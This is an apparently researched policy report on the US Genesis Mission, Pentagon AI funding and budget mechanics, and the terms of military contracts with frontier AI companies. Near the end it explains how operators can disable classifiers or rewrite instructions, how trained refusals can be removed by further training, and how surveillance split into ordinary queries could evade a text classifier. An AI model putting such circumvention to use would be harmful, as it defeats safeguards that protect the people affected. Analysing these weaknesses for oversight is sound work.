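Trump set six deadlines, counted from the day he signed the order.

| Deadline | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send Kratsios at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance | The department published 26 challenges in February |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available from government and industry | A consortium of partners started on 9 February |
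| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely | The March slides showed data and model catalogues with access controls |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review robotic laboratories and automated production facilities | In October the department announced $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge | The department showed a recorded demonstration in July |
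| One year (24 November) | Report to the president on progress | Gil reviewed the first year in interviews published on 20 and 23 November |

The order does not require Wright to publish the inventory of computers, the data plan, the laboratory review or the annual report, so outsiders can check only some of these deadlines. The 26 challenges appeared in time for Kratsios's own 30-day review. The October testbeds for robotic laboratories are a new investment and do not show what the laboratory review found.

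The 270-day deadline matters most because it concerns a working system. Officials first showed the Platform to the public at the department's summit in July, about a month early, but they played a recording (Bordoloi, 2026, in *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit*). A recording cannot show how often the system fails or whether hundreds of research teams can use it at once. The order does not define an "initial operating capability", so the department had wide discretion over what counted as one.

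### The awards of July 2026

On 22 July, the Energy Department announced that it had selected 278 research projects. The White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission the same day, but that figure is not the value of the 278 projects. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), it consists of commitments across the government, and the agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards and funding opportunities. The National Science Foundation, for example, is putting more than $400 million into 20 testbeds and $100 million into datasets prepared for AI.

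The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) confirms that the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The department called the response the largest in its history but did not say how many teams had applied. Gil gave the figure of over 5,000 in an interview for Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). On that count, about one proposal in 18 succeeded.

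The largest award is for Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve nuclear reactors' development time and operating costs. The award is worth $60 million over three years, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Selection only began negotiations, and the department reserved the right to cancel any project before paying.

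In October the department added 12 second-phase projects, worth $159 million in total, and six first-phase projects. The new projects cover subjects including fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes and quantum computing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two announcements.

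There is disagreement about how much of the money is new. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting funds from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission, and by late November Congress had still not passed the mission's funding for 2027.

### Companies, supercomputers and Japan

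The department signed its first agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025. Its partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The consortium that followed had 41 members from industry, nonprofits and philanthropy in July, in addition to the government's own laboratories. Gil counted about 70 participating organisations in November. Over the same period, the partners' commitments rose to $2.5 billion from the more than $800 million that the Department of Energy (2026) reported at the summit.

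Much of that support is in kind, including computing credits, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. This helps researchers who could not otherwise afford a frontier model, but a credit is worth less than the same sum in cash because it buys only one supplier's services. A laboratory may also get used to tools that it will later have to pay for. The companies gain a large group of expert users and a connection to government science.

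The department is also adding its own machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is contributing two new systems, Discovery and Lux, according to Jamison (2026) in *The Genesis Mission*. According to the March slides, which show another system called Equinox, the laboratories' computing centres are growing through partnerships with companies. But the award winners still get their most advanced general models from industry. The main exception is a programme for open-weight scientific models, which began in August with Genesis-Science-1, a model the department introduced with the company Arcee AI.

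Japan became the first foreign partner on 4 June 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) confirms that each country plans to invest $500 million over five years in joint research and computing infrastructure, if its future budgets allow. Eleven teams from 12 American laboratories and 12 Japanese institutions will have access to the department's supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku. One of the first planned projects concerns autonomous laboratories, a central part of the Platform, so Japan is helping to develop the Platform as well as paying for research that uses it.

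### How far this is from an AGI project

Trump's order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, which may explain why people associate it with the race for AGI. But the order calls for much narrower work, on scientific foundation models and on agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Gil has complained that coverage focuses too much on the AI. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* quotes him describing the mission as "AI for something".

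The mission may be relevant to more general AI for two reasons. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that a 2025 budget law that gave the department $150 million for "transformational" AI models also calls for "self-improving" ones. And one of the mission's challenges is to design better microchips, including chips for AI, which could help every developer.

The consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory is building models for particular scientific fields that improve through feedback from research, according to the grants company Granted AI. This is closer to the loop in the alloy example than to a model that redesigns itself. Better chips could have a larger effect, but this would take years and would benefit companies that are already spending far more. The whole $5 billion is less than 2% of what large US technology companies spent on infrastructure in 2025.

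### The military part

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's warheads and oversees the three laboratories that design them: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. All three belong to the consortium, as do five other NNSA plants and sites. According to Jamison, the NNSA's role in the mission includes classified AI development. Sandia leads six of the projects selected in July and is a partner in 17 more (Sandia National Laboratories, 2026).

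Three of the challenges the White House announced in July are plainly about weapons or deterrence. In the first, the Pentagon and the NNSA will use simulations and AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, including large metal castings. In the second, the NNSA will use AI to qualify new materials for nuclear weapons work more quickly. In the third, it will work on tracing nuclear material, or the debris of an explosion, back to its source, which would increase the risk of retaliation for a country that hoped to carry out a nuclear attack anonymously.

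The Pentagon was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). If the White House's $5 billion total includes both years, the Pentagon accounts for about 30% of it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he was particularly interested in quantum computing and digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines or processes that engineers update with real measurements. He hopes such methods will repair weaknesses that outsourcing has caused in the arms industry.

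Unlike Maven and GenAI.mil, these plans concern research and manufacturing. The order does not name the Pentagon, which is obliged to use the Platform only if it takes part. But faster certification could affect the armed forces more than another chatbot would. It is also risky, because a model trained on too few examples of failure might approve a faulty casting, and the fault may stay hidden until someone needs the weapon. The White House describes the simulations as validated, meaning that engineers have compared them with real tests, but the agents that use them will need their own checks.

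The department's published totals do not separate military projects from civilian ones. Its count of 87 laboratory-led projects combines projects led by weapons laboratories with those led by civilian ones. Because a weapons laboratory can lead a purely scientific project, the number of laboratories involved is a poor measure of how much of the research is military.

### Terms for outside partners

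A company that brings a model to the Platform wants to protect its trade secrets, and a university wants to publish. The order leaves the exact terms to Wright but tells him to settle four matters:

- **Intellectual property:** The department must set policies on ownership, licences, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments. In practice, research teams usually keep their inventions and the government receives a right to use them, according to MeriTalk. AI-directed work is harder, because US patent law recognises only human inventors. A team may have to show what its members contributed beyond starting the agent.
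- **Vetting:** The department must check and authorise everyone who uses the Platform. Single sign-on solves only the first half of this problem. It establishes who a user is, but someone still has to decide what that person may see.
- **Classification:** Outside partners must follow the rules on secret information. A model trained on secret records may reproduce parts of them, so its weights can need as much protection as the records.
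- **Export control:** Partners must also obey the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Showing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which matters for universities with many foreign researchers and for the joint teams with Japan.

These controls conflict to some extent with good scientific practice. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) summarises an article in which Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued that scientists must make data, methods and code available for public scrutiny if AI is to be a true partner in science. Partners can do this for most work on fusion or particle physics, but work on weapons components has to be scrutinised by a small group of cleared specialists instead.

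Gil's security plans include one team that uses the strongest available AI to try to break into the system and another that uses it to defend. Both learn from the results. This is sensible for a platform that gathers valuable data behind one login. It tests whether an intruder can get in, but it does not prevent an approved user from doing harm.

### Dual-use biology

That second danger is greatest in biology. Dual-use research can serve both useful and harmful ends, and Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that AI and laboratory automation could make it easier to alter or enhance dangerous pathogens. The mission combines the large biological datasets, capable models and experiment-running robots that worry them. They argue that the government is building these tools before it has finished the rules for them, but they do not claim that the Platform has helped anyone alter or enhance a pathogen.

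In May 2025, Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to replace a withdrawn policy on dual-use research and risky pathogens, revise the standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and find a way to limit dangerous research that receives no federal money. By December 2025, federal health and agriculture agencies had banned funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but several of the other rules were still unfinished.

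Sokhansanj and Arnold propose that the government complete these rules, state how they apply to research that uses AI, and consider legislation. The case against strict controls is that the same tools could speed up work on vaccines, cancer treatment and outbreak detection, and that most biological data are harmless. A database of RNA structures for hardier crops does not need the same protection as instructions for making a virus more contagious. Limits on particular datasets and experiments would therefore hinder less useful research than limits on biology as a whole.

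Vetting works only while the research stays on the Platform. A private scientist could combine a federal model with experiments in an independent laboratory, and Sokhansanj and Arnold doubt that existing rules would cover this. Open-weight models widen this gap, because the department cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Screening DNA orders would help, since a scientist who designs a dangerous sequence on a private computer usually still has to buy the DNA.

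## Where the money and the computing power come from

Gil's complaint that a lack of money limits the Genesis Mission also applies to the Pentagon. The Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, most of which the government would own, for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Congress had approved none of it by the start of December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is spending money from a 2025 law, renting capacity from cloud companies, and using loans, company shares and public land to get others to build what it needs.

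### How a dollar reaches a supplier

Suppose the Pentagon wants to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The money passes through these stages:

1. **Request:** The president sends Congress a budget, and the Pentagon explains each purchase in justification books. Those for 2027 came out in April 2026.
2. **Authorisation:** The armed services committees write the yearly defence act, which can approve the purchase and attach conditions to it.
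3. **Appropriation:** The appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money, which may be more than the president asked for, less, or nothing.
4. **Obligation:** A contracting officer signs a contract, which legally commits the government to pay. Before this, the White House budget office has to release the money to the Pentagon.
5. **Payment:** The Treasury pays as the supplier delivers, sometimes years later.

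The same billion dollars can make headlines at every stage, and only the last two stages put chips in a building.

Appropriated money can be spent only on the purpose Congress names, so a general cannot buy GPUs with money provided to repair barracks. The Antideficiency Act also forbids officials to commit or spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit money before Congress has appropriated it. It bars most voluntary services, so a company cannot start working unpaid and later bill Congress for the work. An official who knowingly breaks the act can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutions are practically unknown, but agencies must report every violation to the president and Congress, and officials can lose their jobs.

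For AI, the act matters most in long contracts such as those for data centres, because a contracting officer normally cannot promise many years of payments with a single year's money. Unless Congress has granted multiyear authority, the supplier bears the risk that a later Congress will stop paying.

Congress also divides defence money into separate accounts, which officials call "colours of money". Operations money is normally available for one year, research money for two and procurement money for three. An AI system can need all of them: procurement money for the chips, research money to adapt a model to military data, and operations money for the monthly cloud bill. A new building usually needs construction money, which comes in a different bill. A programme manager needs permission to move money between accounts, and above certain amounts Congress must approve the move. These divisions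 suit a tank, which is designed before it is built, better than software, which developers keep changing. Congress has therefore let some software programmes pay for everything from one account.

### Reconciliation money

Reconciliation avoids some of these obstacles. The House and Senate first adopt the same budget resolution, which sets how much committees may add to spending. The resulting bill provides the money directly and doesn't need the 60 votes that most other bills need to end debate in the Senate. Budget documents list this money as "mandatory" and the yearly appropriations as "discretionary".

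Republicans used budget reconciliation in July 2025 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion. The AI items in it were fairly small, such as $250 million for the AI work of Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence headquarters, and $450 million for AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding. Gabe Camarillo, a former Army under secretary who now works for the contractor KBR, told ExecutiveGov that the money gave the Pentagon more flexibility because Congress had not divided it into the usual budget categories, which restrict what funds can be spent on. The money also remains available for longer than usual, until September 2029.

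The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee objects, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, that reconciliation provides money only once. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which extends yearly appropriations but not programmes funded through reconciliation. The administration wanted to start multiyear munitions contracts with one-time money, which the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms". The House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. Both committees have a stake in this, because reconciliation takes decisions away from them, but their objection applies well to data centres, which need electricity, staff and new chips long after the first purchase.

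The Senate committee also noted that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 money almost a year after the law passed. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, later said it had obligated $148.5 billion, or 97.5%, by the end of September 2026. If both figures are right and cover the same funds, the Pentagon obligated roughly $70 billion in the last few months of the fiscal year, three years before the money expired. Hurst presented the rate as proof of commitment to rebuilding the military. It shows that the Pentagon can sign contracts quickly, but not whether it bought the right things.

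### What the Pentagon asked for in 2027

The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon wants $350 billion through reconciliation, on top of $1.1 trillion in yearly appropriations. Of the $350 billion, $102.5 billion is for AI and autonomous systems.

| Item | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Secure data centres and a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers |
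| AI infrastructure, operations | $12.3 billion | Operations money for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks |
| AI infrastructure, other equipment | $4.2 billion | Equipment for the same agency |
| Drone purchases | $16.85 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, and a signal to industry to expand |
| Defence against drones | $14.4 billion | Protection for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
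| Drone logistics | $13.53 billion | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
| Drone coordination | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together |
| Drone forces | $4.32 billion | Staff, training and exercises |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Extra money for the projects in Hegseth's strategy |

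The first three rows add up to the $46 billion for what the Pentagon calls "sovereign AI infrastructure". The Pentagon argues that buying GPUs in small, disconnected clusters wastes money, and that a shared system would let it buy in bulk. The plan includes regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, a "strategic training core", and computers in shipping containers for use near the front. The training core suggests that the Pentagon wants to train or at least adapt models itself, as well as run those it buys.

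Only part of the $46 billion is for government-owned infrastructure, although press reports often describe all of it that way. The Pentagon also intends to invest in facilities that contractors own and operate, and more than a quarter of the total is operations money, which can pay for services as well as for running equipment. The AI Arsenal best fits the description of government-owned infrastructure. The Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) sets out plans to build hardened data centres at several sites at once. All of them must meet the standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence, which ordinary commercial data centres do not. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

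All $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal depends on reconciliation, and the regular 2027 budget includes nothing for it. The AI Arsenal belongs to an account that covers equipment for the offices of the secretary and the under secretaries. Under the Pentagon's published plan, that account's regular funding stays below $440 million a year from 2028 to 2031. Other accounts might pay for electricity, but this one would have little left to replace chips that may be out of date within a few years. To replace them, the Pentagon would need another exceptional sum or would have to cut something else.

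The figure of $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" is also real, but it covers more than the drone production many reports describe. Less than a third is for drone purchases and the signal to industry, and almost as much would go to defending against drones. The Department of War's budget briefing, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), describes the sum as a "multi-year investment", so it is not a forecast of military drone spending in 2027 alone.

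The whole $53.6 billion is in one research budget line, under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Officials could probably move money from logistics to interceptors more easily than if Congress had funded each through its own account, but members of Congress would find it harder to check how much of the research budget was spent on leases, staff and purchases.

### What Congress has done

Congress has moved slowly on the $350 billion, mostly because of Trump's own party. In July, House Republicans proposed a reconciliation framework with only $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted the related budget resolution by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). The AI infrastructure request alone would have taken more than three quarters of the $60 billion, at a time when the war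 with Iran had run down missile stocks.

On 12 November Trump told Senate Republicans to pass the full package immediately. Hegseth called $350 billion the minimum, although some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget (Rainey (2026), *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes, with three weeks of sittings left (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" but that one with around $100 billion might have better prospects (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*).

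On 16 November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed another way to fund part of the reconciliation request. Their draft defence bill moves nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The largest share, $40.6 billion, is for new multiyear munitions contracts, and another $9.4 billion is for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. That leaves about $19 billion for everything else, which is too little to cover the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. MeriTalk's account of the bill lists no money for AI infrastructure, though the detailed tables may contain smaller sums. It lists an extra $3 billion for the drone group, about an eighteenth of what the Pentagon wanted.

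The draft is far from becoming law. The committee had not scheduled a debate on it, and a continuing resolution was funding the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*. Such resolutions generally hold agencies to the previous year's amounts and forbid new programmes. The White House has requested exceptions to the next one for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome, among other items (Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*). The AI Arsenal could not start under a continuing resolution without its own exception.

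Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, having won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Republicans can then no longer pass a reconciliation bill alone. Democrats could write one, but Trump would have to sign it. In practice, new money for military AI will need support from both parties, because Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need to end Senate debate on an ordinary appropriations bill, and Trump can veto the result.

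The change of control in Congress does not rule out a military computing programme, which many Democrats might support. But they would have more power over its size and conditions, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and data centres. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expects a final defence total closer to $1 trillion. The AI Arsenal would then compete with munitions for money within the regular budget. Contracts that the Pentagon has already signed with the 2025 money are at less risk. Congress can take back uncommitted funds only by passing a law, which Trump could veto.

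### Loans and company shares

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies in supply chains that matter for defence. Under federal credit rules, it needs an appropriation only for a loan's expected long-term cost to the government, mainly from defaults and low interest rates, and not for the full amount. The 2025 law let the office lend up to $200 billion, and the Pentagon wants $20 billion in 2027 to cover expected losses, or one dollar for every ten the office can lend.

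The office could use such loans to finance chip packaging or power equipment, but critical minerals and missile parts compete for the same money. If more borrowers default than officials predicted, the Treasury covers the difference without a new vote in Congress. An official who is too optimistic about a favoured company can therefore lend more now and leave a later government to pay for the losses.

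The US government has also started buying shares in companies. In the best-known case, the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the American chipmaker Intel in August 2025 in return for $8.9 billion, most of which the company had expected to receive as subsidies. A month earlier, the Pentagon bought shares in the rare earths producer MP Materials.

The Pentagon wants $1 billion for 2027 to set up a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in areas including AI hardware, quantum computing and energy. It intends to ask for this money only once. Returns on investments and proceeds from government assets would then finance the fund, so it would not need a yearly appropriation. This would suit projects that take longer than a budget cycle, but Congress would lose its main opportunity to question what the fund is doing and refuse it money.

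Unlike a grant, shares give taxpayers part of the profit if a company succeeds. But the Pentagon may then be both a company's owner and its largest customer, and officials choosing between rival chips could be tempted to favour the supplier in which the Pentagon holds shares. In June 2026 a Senate defence panel proposed safeguards for direct investments, an oversight board and regular briefings for Congress (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' versions of the yearly defence act as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Congress was still negotiating the final act in late November, so none of these measures was yet in force.

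### Public land for data centres

The US government already owns land that it can lease without first asking Congress for money to build. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which directs the Pentagon to look for suitable sites on military bases and lease them competitively for data centres and related power projects. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases.

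Under the law on military leases, a developer has to pay at least the market value of the land, in cash or in kind, which can include building work or utilities for the base. The developer raises the capital, builds the data centre and looks for customers. It gets a large, guarded site with one landlord, and often better access to power lines than elsewhere.

A data centre on an air base does not necessarily serve the military, because the company normally owns the chips and can rent them to anyone the lease allows. To use them, the Air Force must pay with appropriated money or have negotiated a share of their capacity as part of the rent. Leasing therefore increases the country's computing capacity faster than it increases the Pentagon's. It also does little for a site without enough electricity, since the developer still has to connect to the grid or build a power station.

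### How the request compares with private spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The Pentagon's request of $46 billion for AI infrastructure is about 6% of that total. The four companies' increase over 2025, about $315 billion, is nearly seven times the Pentagon's request.

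These figures count different things. The companies' total covers all their capital spending worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud services that have little to do with AI. The Pentagon's figure is a request that Congress has not granted. It includes $12.3 billion for operations, which a company would not count as capital spending, and the Pentagon could spend some of the rest over several years. It leaves out the Energy Department's supercomputers and any AI hardware hidden in other military budgets.

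Removing the operations money would make the comparison fairer and leaves $33.7 billion. If only half of the companies' spending were for AI, the Pentagon's share would rise to about 9%. Only very different assumptions would make the two amounts similar. The government also benefits from some of the private spending, because it rents computing capacity from the same companies.

The Pentagon does not need to match private companies to get useful capacity. The AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion is about four times the March 2025 value of the hardware in xAI's Colossus, although part of it would pay for buildings and the Pentagon plans to spread it over several sites. That could be plenty for running finished models on closed networks and adapting them to secret data. To train new frontier models year after year, the Pentagon would have to keep buying chips on a scale its regular budget does not provide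 for.

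## How the US military contracts with frontier AI companies

While the Pentagon waits for Congress to fund its own computing centres, it depends on agreements with frontier AI companies for access to their models. The first agreements with the main developers, in 2025, included little detail on how the military could use the models. In 2026 the Pentagon moved models onto classified networks and began to demand stricter terms, and some companies objected.

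### How an other transaction agreement works

The Pentagon often buys new technology through other transaction agreements, which cover research or prototypes and are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The name comes from the statute, which allows "transactions" other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Congress gave NASA this power in 1958, then extended it to Pentagon research in 1989 and to prototypes a few years later.

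An agreements officer signs for the government. This is an official with written authority to commit the Pentagon, so a general who likes a demonstration cannot simply hire the company. Very large prototype deals also need approval from more senior officials. For a prototype agreement, the supplier side normally has to meet one of these conditions:

- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
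- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Parties outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

A senior official can also approve an exception. Whether a company is "nontraditional" depends on its recent defence contracts, not its size, so one worth hundreds of billions of dollars can qualify.

The agreement is exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. The supplier does not have to adopt the government's cost accounting system or accept its standard clauses on patents and data. Losing bidders have fewer grounds for a formal protest. Criminal law, export controls and the Antideficiency Act still apply.

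A prototype can lead to a much larger purchase:

1. The Pentagon describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions.
2. It chooses one or more companies and negotiates the price, milestones and rights with each.
3. The companies build or adapt their products, and the Pentagon usually pays as they reach the milestones.
4. If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and the company completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without a new competition.

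In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, upheld Oracle's complaint about a production award to REAN Cloud, first announced at up to $950 million. It did so because the original agreement had not provided for production and REAN had not finished the prototype.

This procedure suits AI because the product changes during the purchase, so a detailed specification would soon be out of date. It also attracts developers that have plenty of commercial customers and little reason to change their accounting for one more. Holland & Knight expects the Pentagon to rely more on such flexible agreements. But companies compete mainly at the start, before anyone knows which product will be best, and a rival with a better model two years later may never get to bid for production.

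Flexible agreements also need skilled negotiators. An ordinary contract contains standard protections even if an inexperienced official signs it, but under a flexible agreement, an agreements officer who forgets to ask for access to test results may not get it. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the acquisition workforce just as the strategy gives officials more discretion.

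### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have ceilings totalling $800 million, less than 2% of what the Pentagon later requested for AI infrastructure. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's prototype agreement in June, committing about $2 million at signing, or 1% of the maximum.

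The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning work done by AI agents, according to the announcement quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*. The Pentagon also wanted the companies to learn more about national security problems. Emil Michael, its technology chief, later said that it had signed all four "without a lot of specificity", according to Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). The lack of specificity probably helped the Pentagon sign quickly, but it postponed the argument over permitted uses until officials wanted to deploy the models widely.

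### Which companies are on the classified networks

xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems, and OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February. Google followed in April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and it added an eighth, Oracle, a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The others are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Anthropic is missing because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

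Of the eight companies, OpenAI and Google develop frontier models, while Amazon and Oracle are more important as cloud companies that can host other developers' models. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Reflection is a start-up. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that all eight agreed to provide resources to deploy their technology on Impact Level 6 networks, which handle information up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which generally handle more sensitive material. The announcement says that the Pentagon may put the technology to "lawful operational use" but gives no prices or contract terms.

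In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the full contracts. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. Without the contracts, Congress has to rely on what the companies publish and what reporters find out.

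### The limits OpenAI and Google say they kept

OpenAI has published part of its contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a social credit system.

The published wording is narrower than the red line on weapons. It bars a model from independently directing weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not forbid this use where no rule requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies as they exist today, even if they later change. However, the excerpt gives no date for the policies on human control, though it does give one for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons,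 which it cites for testing requirements. Other parts of the contract may close this gap.

OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the text on surveillance within days. An addition published on 2 March forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of "U.S. persons or nationals" (mainly citizens and lawful permanent residents), including with personal data bought from companies. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the new wording covers only intentional surveillance. Warren asked whether the eight contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which analysts collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

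OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates the safeguards itself, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement does not allow. The argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon.

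Google appears to have accepted weaker controls. Its contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to The Information, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

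A company can still choose which projects to join. In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Leaving keeps Google's engineers out of that project, but the general-purpose model the company has already supplied can help with many others.

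### What changes on a classified network

In ordinary commercial use, a developer can replace a model overnight, study how customers misuse it and block an account. A classified network has no open connection to the internet, so each of these tasks needs people or files inside the network. Control depends mostly on who operates the computers, and the usual arrangements look like this:

| Where the model runs | Who updates it | Who can see its use | Who controls the filters |
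|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's ordinary cloud | The developer, at any time | The developer, within the contract's limits | The developer |
| A classified cloud run by a supplier | The supplier's cleared staff, after security approval | Cleared staff whom the government admits | The supplier, subject to the contract |
| Servers run by the government | Government staff, using files from the developer | The government | The government |
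| A device in the field | Whoever maintains the device | Often nobody until it reconnects | Whoever controls the device |

Updates are slow partly because of security approval. Courtney found that approvals in the three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer. The Army may need a separate approval for field equipment even after it has cleared the same AI for its main network.

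Developers also find it harder to see how people use the model. They cannot copy classified prompts to their own offices to find out why a model failed, so their cleared staff have to investigate on the classified network, with the government's permission. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* advises suppliers to settle where prompts, outputs and logs are processed, and whether they may use any of these to improve the model. Suppliers may store this data even if they never train on it.

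Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse some requests, giving it written instructions, and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that look for forbidden requests or answers. Whoever runs the service can switch off a classifier or rewrite the instructions. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so removing them usually takes further training, which is easy for someone who has the weights and much harder for an ordinary user.

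OpenAI's decision to run its own safeguards gives it more control than a written promise would. But a classifier processes only text, so it may catch a request to rank protesters by their political views and still easily miss a surveillance programme that an analyst splits into twenty ordinary database searches. Google also has technical control wherever it runs the filters, but if the reporting is accurate, it has promised to help change them when the government asks.

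### The "any lawful use" clause

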